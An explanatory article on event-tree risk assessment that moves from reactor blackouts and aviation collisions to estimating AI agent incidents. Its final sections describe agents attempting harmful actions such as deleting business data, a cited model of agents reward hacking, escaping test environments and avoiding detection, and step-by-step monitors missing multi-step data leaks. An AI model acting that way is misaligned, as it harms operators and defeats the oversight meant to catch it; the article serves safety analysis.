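# Event-tree risk assessment for AI agent incidents

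## What is an event tree, and how does it produce a risk number?

In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list the ways an accident can happen in a complex system and estimate the frequency and harm of each. Nuclear regulators have relied on PRA since the 1970s, and aviation analysts use similar methods. Its main diagram is the event tree, which starts from one triggering event and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works or fails. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome. To get the frequency of that outcome, analysts multiply the frequency of the triggering event by the probability of each branch along the path.

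Analysts use event trees because the accidents they care about most are too rare for them to estimate the rates by counting. US power reactors ran for about 3,280 reactor-years between 1987 and 2023 (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without any core damage, which is the overheating and breakdown of the nuclear fuel. That record is consistent with a true rate of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years or one in a million, and a regulator could not tell which was right from the record alone.

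Analysts can, however, measure how often the steps toward core damage occur. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update* (Johnson and Ma, 2024), an Idaho National Laboratory report, counted 96 cases of a running reactor losing its outside electricity supply in the same period. Plants also log how often their backup generators start, run and fail. The event tree shows how to combine these measurements.

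### The parts of the tree

An event tree begins with an initiating event, which starts a possible accident sequence. In a reactor, this might be a broken pipe or a power cut. The systems that could respond are listed across the top of the diagram, usually in the order they would be needed. Each is a barrier, meaning anything that can stop the sequence or limit its harm. At each barrier, the path splits into two branches, one for success and one for failure. Each path ends in an end state, such as "safe shutdown" or "core damage".

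An event tree combines a frequency with probabilities. The initiating event has a frequency, such as the number of occurrences per year or per flight hour. Each barrier has a conditional probability of failure, which is its chance, between zero and one, of failing when the sequence reaches it. Multiplying a frequency by a probability gives another frequency, so each end state is also measured in occurrences per year or per flight hour.

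In symbols, for an initiating event I and the outcomes B₁, B₂ and so on at the barriers along one path:

f(end state) = f(I) × P(B₁ | I) × P(B₂ | I, B₁) × … × P(Bₙ | I, B₁, …, Bₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each probability is conditional on everything before it on the path, including the nature of the initiating event. For example, a crew's chance of restoring power within four hours is different after a blown relay than after a hurricane. An analyst who treats barriers as independent when they share a weakness can badly understate the result. If several paths lead to the same end state, the analyst adds their frequencies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, states the same rule in words in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

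The formula also lets the analyst check the arithmetic. The probabilities of success and failure at each branch add up to one, so the frequencies of all the end states must add up to the frequency of the initiating event. If they do not, the analyst has left out a path or counted one twice.

### Fault trees

An analyst can calculate a simple device's failure probability by dividing failures by attempts. An emergency power system, which has generators, fuel pumps, cooling circuits, breakers and batteries, may fail as a whole too rarely for this method to work. The analyst instead draws a fault tree, a diagram that traces one failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. According to the NRC's introductory page, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, each heading in the event tree gets this kind of analysis.

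Fault trees mostly use two kinds of gate. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must happen to cause the failure above it, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the probabilities very nearly add, as long as they are small.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a plant has two diesel generators, either of which can carry the load. Each generator has a 0.01 chance of failing to start and a 0.03 chance of stopping while it runs, so its total chance of failing is about 0.04. If the two fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016. Bad fuel from a shared tank would also stop both, with probability 0.001. This raises the probability of system failure to about 0.0026, and bad fuel accounts for more than a third of that.

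Minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of failures that bring the system down. This tree has five: four pairs of generator faults, and a fuel failure alone. Listing them is useful even without probabilities, because a cut set with only one member identifies a failure that the backup does not protect against.

A generator can be broken down into parts, and those parts into smaller parts, so the analyst has to decide where to stop. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the NRC's teaching text, says that analysts who want a failure probability should break the system down to component failures for which they can get data.

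### A worked tree: loss of outside power

A nuclear plant needs electricity, mainly to pump cooling water through the core, which stays hot after the reactor shuts down. This power normally comes from the grid. When the grid supply fails, emergency diesel generators have to start. If they fail too, the plant is in a station blackout, and the operators have limited time to restore power. Johnson and Ma note that loss of outside power can account for most of the risk from internal events at some plants.

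Analysts measure the frequency of the initiating event. US reactors lost outside power 32 times in 1,362 reactor-years of operation between 2009 and 2023, or 0.0235 times per reactor-year. For a single reactor, that is about once every 43 years of operation.

In *System Study*, Ma (2025) solved the fault trees of the emergency power systems at 93 US reactors. For systems that need only one of their two generators, the mean probability of failure during a 24-hour run is 0.00297, or about one in 340. Ma calculated this from measured component failures and left out human error and repair, so it covers only the machinery.

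The last branch depends on how long the power stays out. Johnson and Ma fitted curves to 85 outages from 1997 to 2023 to estimate the chance that power would still be out after a given number of hours. After four hours, the chance is 22% for faults in the wider grid, 27% for faults in the plant's switchyard, 35% for faults inside the plant, and 59% for severe weather. Weighting these by how often each cause appears among the 32 events gives an average of 0.372.

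The four-hour deadline is illustrative. So is the assumption that missing it always means core damage.

| Generators | Outside power within four hours | End state | Probability, given the loss of power | Frequency per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Safe | 0.99703 | 23,421 |
| Fail | Restored | Blackout, core intact | 0.00297 × 0.628 = 0.00187 | 44 |
| Fail | Not restored | Core damage | 0.00297 × 0.372 = 0.00110 | 26 |
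| All paths | | | 1.00000 | 23,491 |

The probabilities add up to one, and the frequencies add up to the 23,491 losses of power per million reactor-years that the tree started with, so no path is missing. The frequency of core damage is 26 per million reactor-years, or once in about 39,000. American reactors ran for a combined 86 reactor-years in 2023. At that rate, the country would have one such accident about every 450 years on average, but every number behind the estimate, apart from the deadline and what follows it, comes from only a few decades of records.

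The result is almost certainly too high for a real plant. Under Johnson and Ma's definition, some equipment may still work during a station blackout, such as batteries, certain cooling systems and extra generators that some sites keep for this purpose. A full tree would give this equipment its own branches, each of which would reduce the 26. The example also counts a generator that fails in the twentieth hour as if it had never started, although the grid has had most of a day to recover by then. Ma also calculated a version that leaves out failures during running and failures of cooling. Its mean of 0.000924 would lower core damage to about 8 per million.

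Changing one branch at a time shows which assumptions matter. Allowing eight hours to restore power instead of four lowers the 26 to 17. Using 0.000445, the mean Ma found for plants where any one of four or more power sources is enough, lowers it to about 4. An engineer deciding between longer-lasting batteries and more generators can learn from that comparison even while doubting the totals.

Conditioning on the cause of the power loss shows how much severe weather contributes to the risk. Weather started 10 of the 32 losses of power, but it accounts for half of the core damage frequency (13 of the 26 per million) because storms keep the power off for longer. Using the average of 0.372 on every path would give the same total but understate weather's share. This tree is still crude because it gives the generators the same chance of failing in a tornado as on a calm day.

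All of these inputs are uncertain. Ma's 90% range for the two-generator plants is from less than one in a million to 0.01, partly because the plants differ and partly because the component data are uncertain. Using the top of that range, with the other inputs unchanged, would raise core damage from 26 to 87 per million. The initiating frequency is also changing. Johnson and Ma found a falling trend over the last ten years of their data, with no losses of outside power in 2022 or 2023. In practice, analysts put a distribution on every input and report a distribution for the result.

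### From frequencies to risk

A frequency of core damage leaves open how much harm follows. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the definition that most of the field still starts from. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answer is a list in which each line holds a scenario s, its likelihood p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole list:

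R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}

An event tree fills in such a list directly. Each path is a scenario, the formula gives its likelihood, and the end state determines the damage. The loss-of-power tree produces three lines, and a full plant assessment produces many more because it includes every initiating event the analysts can think of.

Kaplan and Garrick preferred "probability and consequence" to the common shorthand "risk is probability times consequence", which they thought misleading. For example, a loss of $1,000 every year and a loss of $1 billion once in a million years both average $1,000 a year, but nobody would prepare for them in the same way. To keep the difference visible, Kaplan and Garrick sorted the scenarios by severity and added up the likelihoods from the worst one down. The resulting curve shows the likelihood of at least a given amount of damage. Because the inputs are uncertain,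 they argued that a full statement of risk requires a family of such curves.

Kaplan and Garrick also separated two ideas that are both called "probability". In their usage, a frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as 32 power losses in 1,362 reactor-years. They kept "probability" for a degree of belief, such as an analyst's confidence that next year's rate will be close to the past one. Assessing rare accidents requires both. They accepted the criticism that no list of scenarios is ever complete, and proposed an extra entry for everything nobody had thought of, with its own probability.

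Nuclear practice splits risk assessment into three levels. Level 1 adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage, Level 2 estimates how often radioactive material then escapes and how much, and Level 3 covers the harm to people and land. The uncertainty grows at each level. Plant systems are well understood, according to the NRC, whereas the harm outside the plant depends on factors such as the wind at the time.

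### Where the method came from

In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission, met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The commission had recruited Rasmussen to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident, as Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. A modern reactor had thousands of safety components, and Rasmussen proposed to analyze them with fault trees.

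The commission promoted nuclear power, and its officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, as the NRC acknowledges in a short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*. Until the late 1960s, engineers had neither the data nor an accepted method to show this.

The NRC published the result in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call WASH-1400, after its report number. It was the first full-scope use of PRA. The NRC disavowed the executive summary because of fierce criticism of the study, but the group that reviewed the study recommended that the NRC use fault trees and event trees more widely. Vesely and colleagues produced their handbook in response.

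A second large study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), or NUREG-1150, updated the 1975 work and covered five American plants. Its analysts estimated how often accidents that begin inside the plant would damage the core, and for two plants they also included accidents with external causes. They also assessed how well the containment, the structure around the reactor, would hold.

Here, an agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running commands or sending messages. An agent incident is an event in which an agent's action had, or nearly had, a harmful effect that its operator had not authorised. So far there have been too few of the worst incidents to estimate their rate reliably, but people can test and count the steps that would lead to one, such as an automatic check letting a dangerous command through. Reactor analysts were in the same position when they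 turned to event trees.

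## Where do the numbers come from when accidents are rare?

Analysts fill in an event tree from operating records and equipment tests, and use expert judgement where those don't provide enough data. Idaho National Laboratory has helped the NRC analyze operating data from American nuclear plants since the 1980s. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Ma) lists the program's outputs, including initiating-event frequencies and component failure rates. Plants use these industry-wide figures in their own assessments.

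### Records, tests and judgement

A single reactor loses outside power too rarely for analysts to estimate the rate from its own history, so they pool the records of all reactors and treat them as the history of one plant. The *Loss of Offsite Power 2009 Update* (2011), which uses records from 1986 to 2009, reports 37 losses of power at running reactors, or 0.0280 per reactor-year. Johnson and Ma found a rate of 0.0235 for 2009 to 2023.

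Those totals are close, but the mix of causes changed. Severe weather cut the power 8 times in 2,076 reactor-years in the older data and 10 times in 1,362 reactor-years in the newer data, nearly double the rate. With so few events, chance could explain the difference. Pooling more years gives an analyst more events to count, but requires assuming that the weather, the grid and the plants have stayed much the same. The rate also depends on whether a reactor is running. In the older data, reactors that were shut down lost outside power at a rate of 0.171 per year, six times the rate for running reactors.

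Analysts count failures per demand (each time the equipment has to start) for equipment that normally stands idle, such as an emergency generator, and failures per hour for running equipment. Routine tests supply many of the demands, so analysts can learn how reliable a plant's generators are without waiting for a power cut. The failure probability of 0.00297 in the loss-of-power tree is based on records from 1998 to 2024, which Ma took from an industry database.

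A single plant often runs too few tests to estimate a failure rate from them alone. Analysts therefore start from the industry average and adjust it with the plant's results, a method called Bayesian updating. In an invented example, the industry average is 3 failures per 1,000 starts, and the analyst gives it the same weight as 500 starts, so it counts as 1.5 failures in 500 starts. The plant then records 1 failure in 100 tests. Adding the two gives 2.5 failures in 600 starts, or about 0.0042 per start, which lies between the industry's 0.003 and the plant's 0.01. If the plant had recorded no failures, the estimate would be 0.0025, whereas the plant's tests alone would give an implausible zero.

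The weight of 500 is a choice, and it matters most when a plant has little data of its own. The method also assumes that the underlying failure rate stays constant. If engineers have redesigned a generator, its old test results are a poor guide to how often it will fail now. BSEE, the US offshore drilling regulator, flags the constant-rate condition in its *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications (DRAFT)* (2016).

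Even a long test record may cover the wrong failure. Hunter (2021) faced this problem in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, an analysis for the NRC of a storm at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Plants test whether their relief valves open to release steam, but not whether the valves close again, and a valve stuck open drains cooling water from the reactor. Hunter therefore distrusted the newer estimates of the probability that a valve sticks open and used 0.096 from the 1990 study *Severe Accident Risks*, while noting that it might be too high.

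Some inputs have no useful operating record. Hunter needed the probability that operators would fail to connect a firewater pump to the reactor, and entered 0.1, a deliberately cautious value that NRC guidance suggests for actions nobody has studied in detail. For the portable pumps and generators that plants keep for long blackouts, the model's developers had filled in the chance of human error with placeholder values they considered reasonable. Hunter multiplied those error probabilities by five, which raised the plant's estimated risk by 135%, and then divided them by five, which lowered it by 27%.

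For larger questions, analysts convene panels of specialists. In *Severe Accident Risks*, the specialists gave ranges of values for questions such as how the containment would behave in a meltdown, and the analysts combined their answers. This lets others inspect the specialists' judgement, but it adds no new observations.

### Scoring a near miss

The group that reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1978 also wanted the NRC to learn from precursors. A precursor is a real event that went part of the way along an accident path before a barrier stopped it. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered core damage, and an inquiry into the accident called for systematic study of operating experience. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in response. The procedure, which the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out in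 detail, runs roughly as follows:

1. Plants must report certain failures and shutdowns to the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory checks the reports against a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and drops about 85% of them.
2. An NRC analyst reviews the rest. A quick calculation with pessimistic assumptions is often enough to show that an event posed little risk.
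3. For the remaining events, the analyst takes the NRC's risk model of that particular plant, which consists of event trees and fault trees, and changes it to match what happened. The initiating event gets a probability of 1, and so does the failure of each barrier that failed. Barriers that worked, or that the event never tested, keep their usual failure probabilities.
4. The analyst solves the model again. The result is the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that an event like this one would have ended in core damage.
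5. Other NRC staff check the work, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any event that counts as a precursor.

The storm at Duane Arnold shows the calculation at work. On August 10, 2020, a derecho (a long, fast-moving line of thunderstorms) struck the plant with winds above 100 miles per hour and damaged all six of its outside power sources. The main settings in Hunter's model were these:

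| What happened | Setting in the model |
|---|---|
| The storm cut off outside power | Loss of power from weather has probability 1, and every other initiating event 0 |
| No outside line was available for about 23 hours | Attempts to restore power within 12 hours fail |
| Debris clogged a strainer in the cooling water for one generator | The strainer fails, though operators may bypass it |
| A firewater pump was undergoing maintenance | The pump is out of service unless operators restore it |
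| Both diesel generators started and kept running | Each generator keeps its usual probability of failure |

The last row matters most. Both generators worked, and the reactor was never close to melting, but the analysis estimates how often such a day would end in core damage. Hunter put the probability at 8 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 1,250, with a 90% range from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³. The most likely path to core damage accounts for about 35% of that probability. In it, both generators fail, both steam-driven cooling pumps fail, and nobody restores power within half an hour.

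The simple tree for loss of outside power would have given 0.00297 for the same day, because the generators would have been its only remaining barrier. The fuller model also includes the steam-driven pumps and portable equipment. Without the portable equipment, Hunter's estimate rises about tenfold, to 7.8 × 10⁻³. Yet the analysts knew least about this equipment's reliability. Early industry data suggested that it fails 2 to 10 times as often as permanently installed machinery, and Hunter chose a factor of three.

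An event counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page calls a precursor "important" at 10⁻⁴ or higher and "significant" at 10⁻³ or higher. The threshold for counting as a precursor is sometimes higher for initiating events, because the NRC also compares each one with a standard, fairly routine type of shutdown at the same plant.

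On July 24, 2024, a fire in an electrical switchyard cut off outside power to Unit 1 of the South Texas Project and shut down the reactor. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists the event's score as 4 × 10⁻⁶, 200 times lower than Duane Arnold's for the same kind of initiating event. Duane Arnold had only two emergency generators and no neighboring reactor to borrow power from, and the storm kept its outside power off for a day.

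Because the threshold varies between plants, a count of precursors is a rough measure of danger. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is higher than the South Texas score. The fire did not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

Hunter counted 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Precursors give analysts far more data than accidents do, but the most serious precursors are also rare.

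The NRC also scores faults discovered without an emergency. In October 2024, a test at South Texas Unit 1 revealed that a loose wire had left operators unable to open a relief valve since November 2021. The analyst calculates how much such a fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted, counting at most one year. *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function* (Hunter, 2025) reports 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ from the plant model, which is below the threshold. But the model left out fires inside the plant, and six other faults or events had overlapped with the valve fault. Adding rough estimates for the fires and the overlaps raised the score to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which made the loose wire a precursor.

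### Arguing for one in a billion

A new airliner has no operating record, yet regulators must decide whether it is safe before it carries passengers. In the United States, section 25.1309 of the airworthiness rules for large transport airplanes governs the aircraft's systems, such as its flight controls and electrical power. The rule ties the allowed probability of a failure to the severity of its effect. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the numbers in its guidance:

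| Worst effect of the failure | Severity | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | Minor | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Much smaller safety margins, or discomfort and possible injuries | Major | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million or less |
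| Many deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Catastrophic | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

The figure of one in a billion came from a rough calculation. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per 10 million hours from all systems combined. They assumed that an airplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

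Nobody can confirm by flying that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without the failure. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year (both illustrative figures), would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

Manufacturers argue for the number instead. Their engineers list the ways each function could fail, assign each failure a severity, and draw fault trees down to parts whose failure rates they can measure. Suppose, for illustration, that an airplane loses control only if two separate channels fail in the same hour, and that each channel fails once in 32,000 hours. Tests and service records can support that rate. If the channels fail independently, the chance of losing both in a given hour is one in 32,000 squared, or about one in a billion. Independence is a claim about the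 design, and engineers have to defend it by looking for shared power supplies, shared wiring routes and other common weaknesses.

The rule also includes requirements that do not depend on the calculated probabilities. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. A 2024 revision added limits on hidden faults, which can disable a barrier long before anyone needs it, as the loose wire at South Texas did.

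A programming error is either present or absent, and engineers have no accepted way to give it a failure rate per hour. The fault tree therefore includes no probability for coding errors. Instead, the FAA asks for stricter design, review and testing of software whose failure would be more severe. If engineers class a failure's severity too low, it faces a weaker standard, as critics of the Boeing 737 MAX assessments pointed out.

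### Counting close encounters

Section 25.1309 covers failures inside one airplane. Two airplanes in perfect working order can still collide, and for that risk analysts start from traffic:

f(collision) = f(encounter) × P(collision | encounter)

An encounter occurs when two aircraft pass within a chosen distance of each other. Radar and position broadcasts record thousands of encounters, so analysts can measure the encounter rate. The chance that an encounter ends in a collision depends on how the aircraft are moving and whether anyone notices in time. Because collisions are rare, analysts usually estimate this chance by simulation.

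This is the closest parallel in aviation to the risk from an AI agent. For an agent, the analyst starts by counting opportunities, which are situations where a severe harmful action is within the agent's reach. The analyst then multiplies that count by the agent's propensity, the probability that it attempts the action given an opportunity. The parallel is inexact because the chance of collision per encounter already includes the failure of every remaining barrier, whereas an agent's attempt must still get past the remaining barriers to cause harm.

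A collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport showed the uses and limits of such counts. At about 8:48 p.m. on January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile southeast of the airport. All 67 people on both aircraft died, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents.

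Several barriers should have kept the aircraft apart. Helicopters followed a published path, Route 4, with altitude limits. Air traffic controllers could warn the crews, and an automatic conflict alert backed up the controllers. Under visual separation, pilots could take responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft by sight. Traffic-alerting equipment gave another chance to react.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes weaknesses in all of these barriers. The helicopter route ran too close to the approach path for runway 33. Controllers relied heavily on visual separation, although pilots have trouble spotting other aircraft, including when they wear night vision goggles. Helicopters and airplanes used separate radio frequencies, and some transmissions blocked others. Workload and combined control positions in the tower added to the risk, and the alerting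 equipment had gaps.

The data on close encounters already existed. In March 2025 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, announced a count of 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, as FlightGlobal reported. The aircraft came extremely close in 85 of them, according to Flying magazine. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, later presented the board with monthly averages from several tracking systems:

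| Event near the airport | Average per month |
|---|---|
| Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |
| Airplane and helicopter within 1,000 feet | 65.6 |
| Cockpit system tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid a collision | 15 |
| Airplane and helicopter within 500 feet | 5.6 |

Homendy's total also works out to 390 a month, so it appears to use the widest of these definitions. The figures for 1,000 and 500 feet cover January 2018 to February 2025. Price reported that early and later estimates had conflicted, and that no standard definition of a close encounter existed. The count varies by a factor of 70 depending on the definition, so the probability of collision per encounter must vary by the same factor in the opposite direction. An analyst who combines a count based on one definition with a probability based on another will get a meaningless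 answer.

The FAA could have learned from these numbers, years earlier, that airplanes and helicopters were passing within 500 feet of each other more than once a week. It could also have seen that one barrier often failed, since 49% of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded the altitude limits at least once. Pilots and controllers had been filing more than 18 reports of close calls a year, but hardly anyone combined this evidence. Price found that some of the tracking systems were not used to monitor close encounters before the accident, and that the Army's own safety system contained no records of near misses. The NTSB's probable cause included the FAA's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data.

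The encounter counts could not have given the probability of a collision. From 2018 to 2024, there were about 470 encounters within 500 feet and no collisions. The 95% rule used for flight testing puts the chance of collision at no more than 3 in 470 per encounter. At 67 encounters a year, that allows up to 0.43 collisions a year, or one every 2.3 years. But seven years without a collision give the same limit (3 divided by 7) without any encounter data, because the encounter count cancels out. The count improves the estimate only if the analyst has separate evidence about how often encounters turn into collisions.

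Geometry is one possible source of that evidence. Suppose that two aircraft collide if their centers pass within 50 feet of each other, and that passes within 500 feet are spread evenly over the circle of that radius. One pass in 100 would then be a collision, or two collisions every three years. The record before 2025 nearly rules out that rate. An even spread would also produce four times as many passes within 1,000 feet as within 500, but the ratio in Price's measured counts was almost 12. Very close passes were rarer than they would be by chance, presumably because pilots and controllers were keeping the aircraft apart.

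If passes keep becoming rarer at that measured rate down to 50 feet, the estimate is one collision in about 53 years. If the aircraft collide at 100 feet instead, it is one in 4.5 years. All versions use the same measured counts, but the estimates range from 18 months to about 53 years, depending on the assumptions about the last few hundred feet.

The accident itself narrows the range only a little. One collision in about 480 encounters within 500 feet is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one in 86 to one in 19,000. The sample is also biased, because investigators examined this airport's records this closely only after a collision there.

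The NTSB acted without knowing the missing probability. In March 2025 it urged the FAA to permanently ban helicopters from the stretch of Route 4 near the airport whenever airliners were using runway 33 or the same runway in the opposite direction. Reducing the number of encounters lowers the risk of a collision even when the probability per encounter is unknown.

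## How is the tree drawn for an AI agent?

The tree for an AI agent begins with the frequency of opportunities and the agent's propensity. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of harmful attempts:

f(attempt) = f(opportunity) × P(attempt | opportunity)

The frequency of opportunities depends mainly on how many sessions people run and which tools, passwords and data they give the agent. The propensity to attempt the harmful action depends on the model and the situation. Researchers measure it by placing a model in the same dangerous situation many times and counting the attempts. If a company's agents have 1,000 opportunities a year and attempt the harmful action in 2% of them, the company should expect 20 attempts a year.

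Expected harm also depends on severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a benchmark's failure rate by the prevalence of the tested situation in real use and by the severity of the result. Current benchmarks report only the failure rate. A rate of 2% could mean thousands of attempts a year or almost none, depending on how often users put the model in the tested situation.

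### From an attempt to a severe loss

After an attempt (A) at an opportunity (O), four more things have to go wrong. The guardrail misses the action (G), the human reviewer approves it (H), the environment lets it take effect (E), and recovery fails (R). The environment here means permissions, network limits and similar restrictions. For example, a command to delete a database does nothing if the agent's account can only read it. The full formula is:

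f(severe loss) = f(O) × P(A | O) × P(G | O, A) × P(H | O, A, G) × P(E | O, A, G, H) × P(R | O, A, G, H, E)

As in the reactor formula, each probability is conditional on everything before it. P(H | O, A, G) is the chance that a reviewer approves a dangerous action that the guardrail has missed. Such actions may be harder to recognize than dangerous actions in general, so a reviewer's average miss rate could be the wrong value for this term.

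Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, gives a shorter version with three factors: the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure causes harm, and the expected severity. All three are conditional on the whole configured system, meaning the model and its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. Srivastava asks the analyst to specify one path to harm and one unit of exposure before estimating anything, and warns that the formula is an identity and has not been validated as a forecasting model.

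Most of the agent's factors have a rough counterpart in a nuclear assessment:

| Factor for the agent | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|
| Frequency of opportunities | Frequency of losing outside power |
| Propensity | Probability that an operator takes a wrong action |
| Guardrail misses | Emergency generators fail |
| Human review misses | Operators fail to connect a backup pump |
| Environment lets the action take effect | Containment fails to hold radioactive material |
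| Recovery fails | Outside power stays off too long |

Propensity fits the comparison with a reactor least well. A reactor that loses outside power always needs cooling, so every initiating event tests the barriers. An agent with an opportunity to do harm usually doesn't, which leaves the barriers nothing to stop. The environment also acts at a different point in the sequence, since containment is a reactor's last defense, while an agent's permissions act before any damage occurs.

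Analysts can divide the chain in other ways. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) models an intrusion by AI agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in five stages: the agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escapes its test environment, gains usable access, keeps that access, and avoids detection. All the probabilities rest on assumptions. The chain has no separate factor for opportunities, so it gives a probability per simulated run. An analyst would still need a count of real runs to get a yearly frequency.

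### A worked example

Every input in this example is illustrative. A company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a year, and 1 in 1,000 gives the agent one opportunity to delete important business data. The agent's propensity is 2%. The guardrail misses 10% of attempts, reviewers miss 85% of what the guardrail lets through, and recovery fails 10% of the time. The agent's account has permission to delete the data, so the environment factor is 1.

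| End state | Calculation | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 1,000 × 0.98 | 980 |
| Blocked by the guardrail | 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.90 | 18 |
| Caught by human review | 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Recovered | 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.85 × 0.90 | 1.53 |
| Severe loss | 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.85 × 0.10 | 0.17 |
| All opportunities | | 1,000 |

A rate of 0.17 severe losses a year is about one every six years. If the losses occur independently, the company has a 16% chance of at least one in any given year.

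Halving any factor halves the severe losses, but the effects earlier in the tree differ:

| Factor halved | New value | Attempts | Deletions that take effect | Severe losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 20 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| Opportunities | 1 in 2,000 sessions | 10 | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| Propensity | 1% | 10 | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| Guardrail miss rate | 5% | 20 | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| Review miss rate | 42.5% | 20 | 0.85 | 0.085 |
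| Failed recovery | 5% | 20 | 1.7 | 0.085 |

Better recovery doesn't reduce the number of deletions, which stays at 1.7. That matters if each deletion stops work for a day until the backups are running. The effort needed to halve the miss rate also differs. The guardrail has to catch 95% of attempts instead of 90%, while the reviewers have to catch 57.5% instead of 15%.

Removing a barrier from the tree shows how much it contributes. Severe losses rise tenfold to 1.7 a year without the guardrail, but only to 0.2 without the reviewers. The company could also remove the agent's permission to delete data in nine out of ten of these situations, which would lower the losses to 0.017 a year even if nobody knew the propensity. Measured miss rates vary widely, so a real tree needs a range at each branch.

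### What counts as an opportunity?

The company could count tasks or tool calls instead of sessions. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command. If each opportunity lasts ten tool calls, counting by call gives 10,000 opportunities and a propensity of about 0.2% per call, which again comes to 20 attempts. An analyst who multiplies 10,000 calls by the 2% measured per session gets 200 attempts, ten times too many. Mismatched definitions of a close encounter cause the same error in aviation.

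*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a formula for converting the chance of a harmful action at each step, h, into the chance of at least one in T steps, 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. If h is 0.2%, the chance over ten steps is 1.98%. The formula assumes that h is the same at every step, which may not hold when an agent can try again after a block.

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as one attempt. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reviewed 102 safety evaluations of agents and found 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of running time. Rates in different units must be converted before they can be compared.

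The available data sometimes dictate the choice of unit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers' agents. It counted calls because the researchers had no reliable way to group the requests into sessions. An AI classifier labeled 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% as having a person involved in some way, and 0.8% as irreversible. Agents that make many calls per job count for more in such a sample.

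The 0.8% does not measure how often opportunities arise. Many irreversible actions are harmless, such as emailing a customer, which is one of Anthropic's examples. The figure also omits opportunities that agents did not use, because it covers only actions they took.

Counting single calls can also hide harm that builds up over several steps. An agent might read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary to an outsider, and each step could look acceptable on its own. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied 357 simulated runs of a Claude model on office and technical tasks. An AI judge that checked one step at a time caught 52.6% of the runs that ended in a violation. Violations occurred in 3% of debugging runs and in all of the research and communication runs. The figure for research and communication may be inflated, because the labels could not show whether an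 agent had removed the sensitive details before sending an email. For leaks of this kind, a session or a task is a better unit to count than a call.

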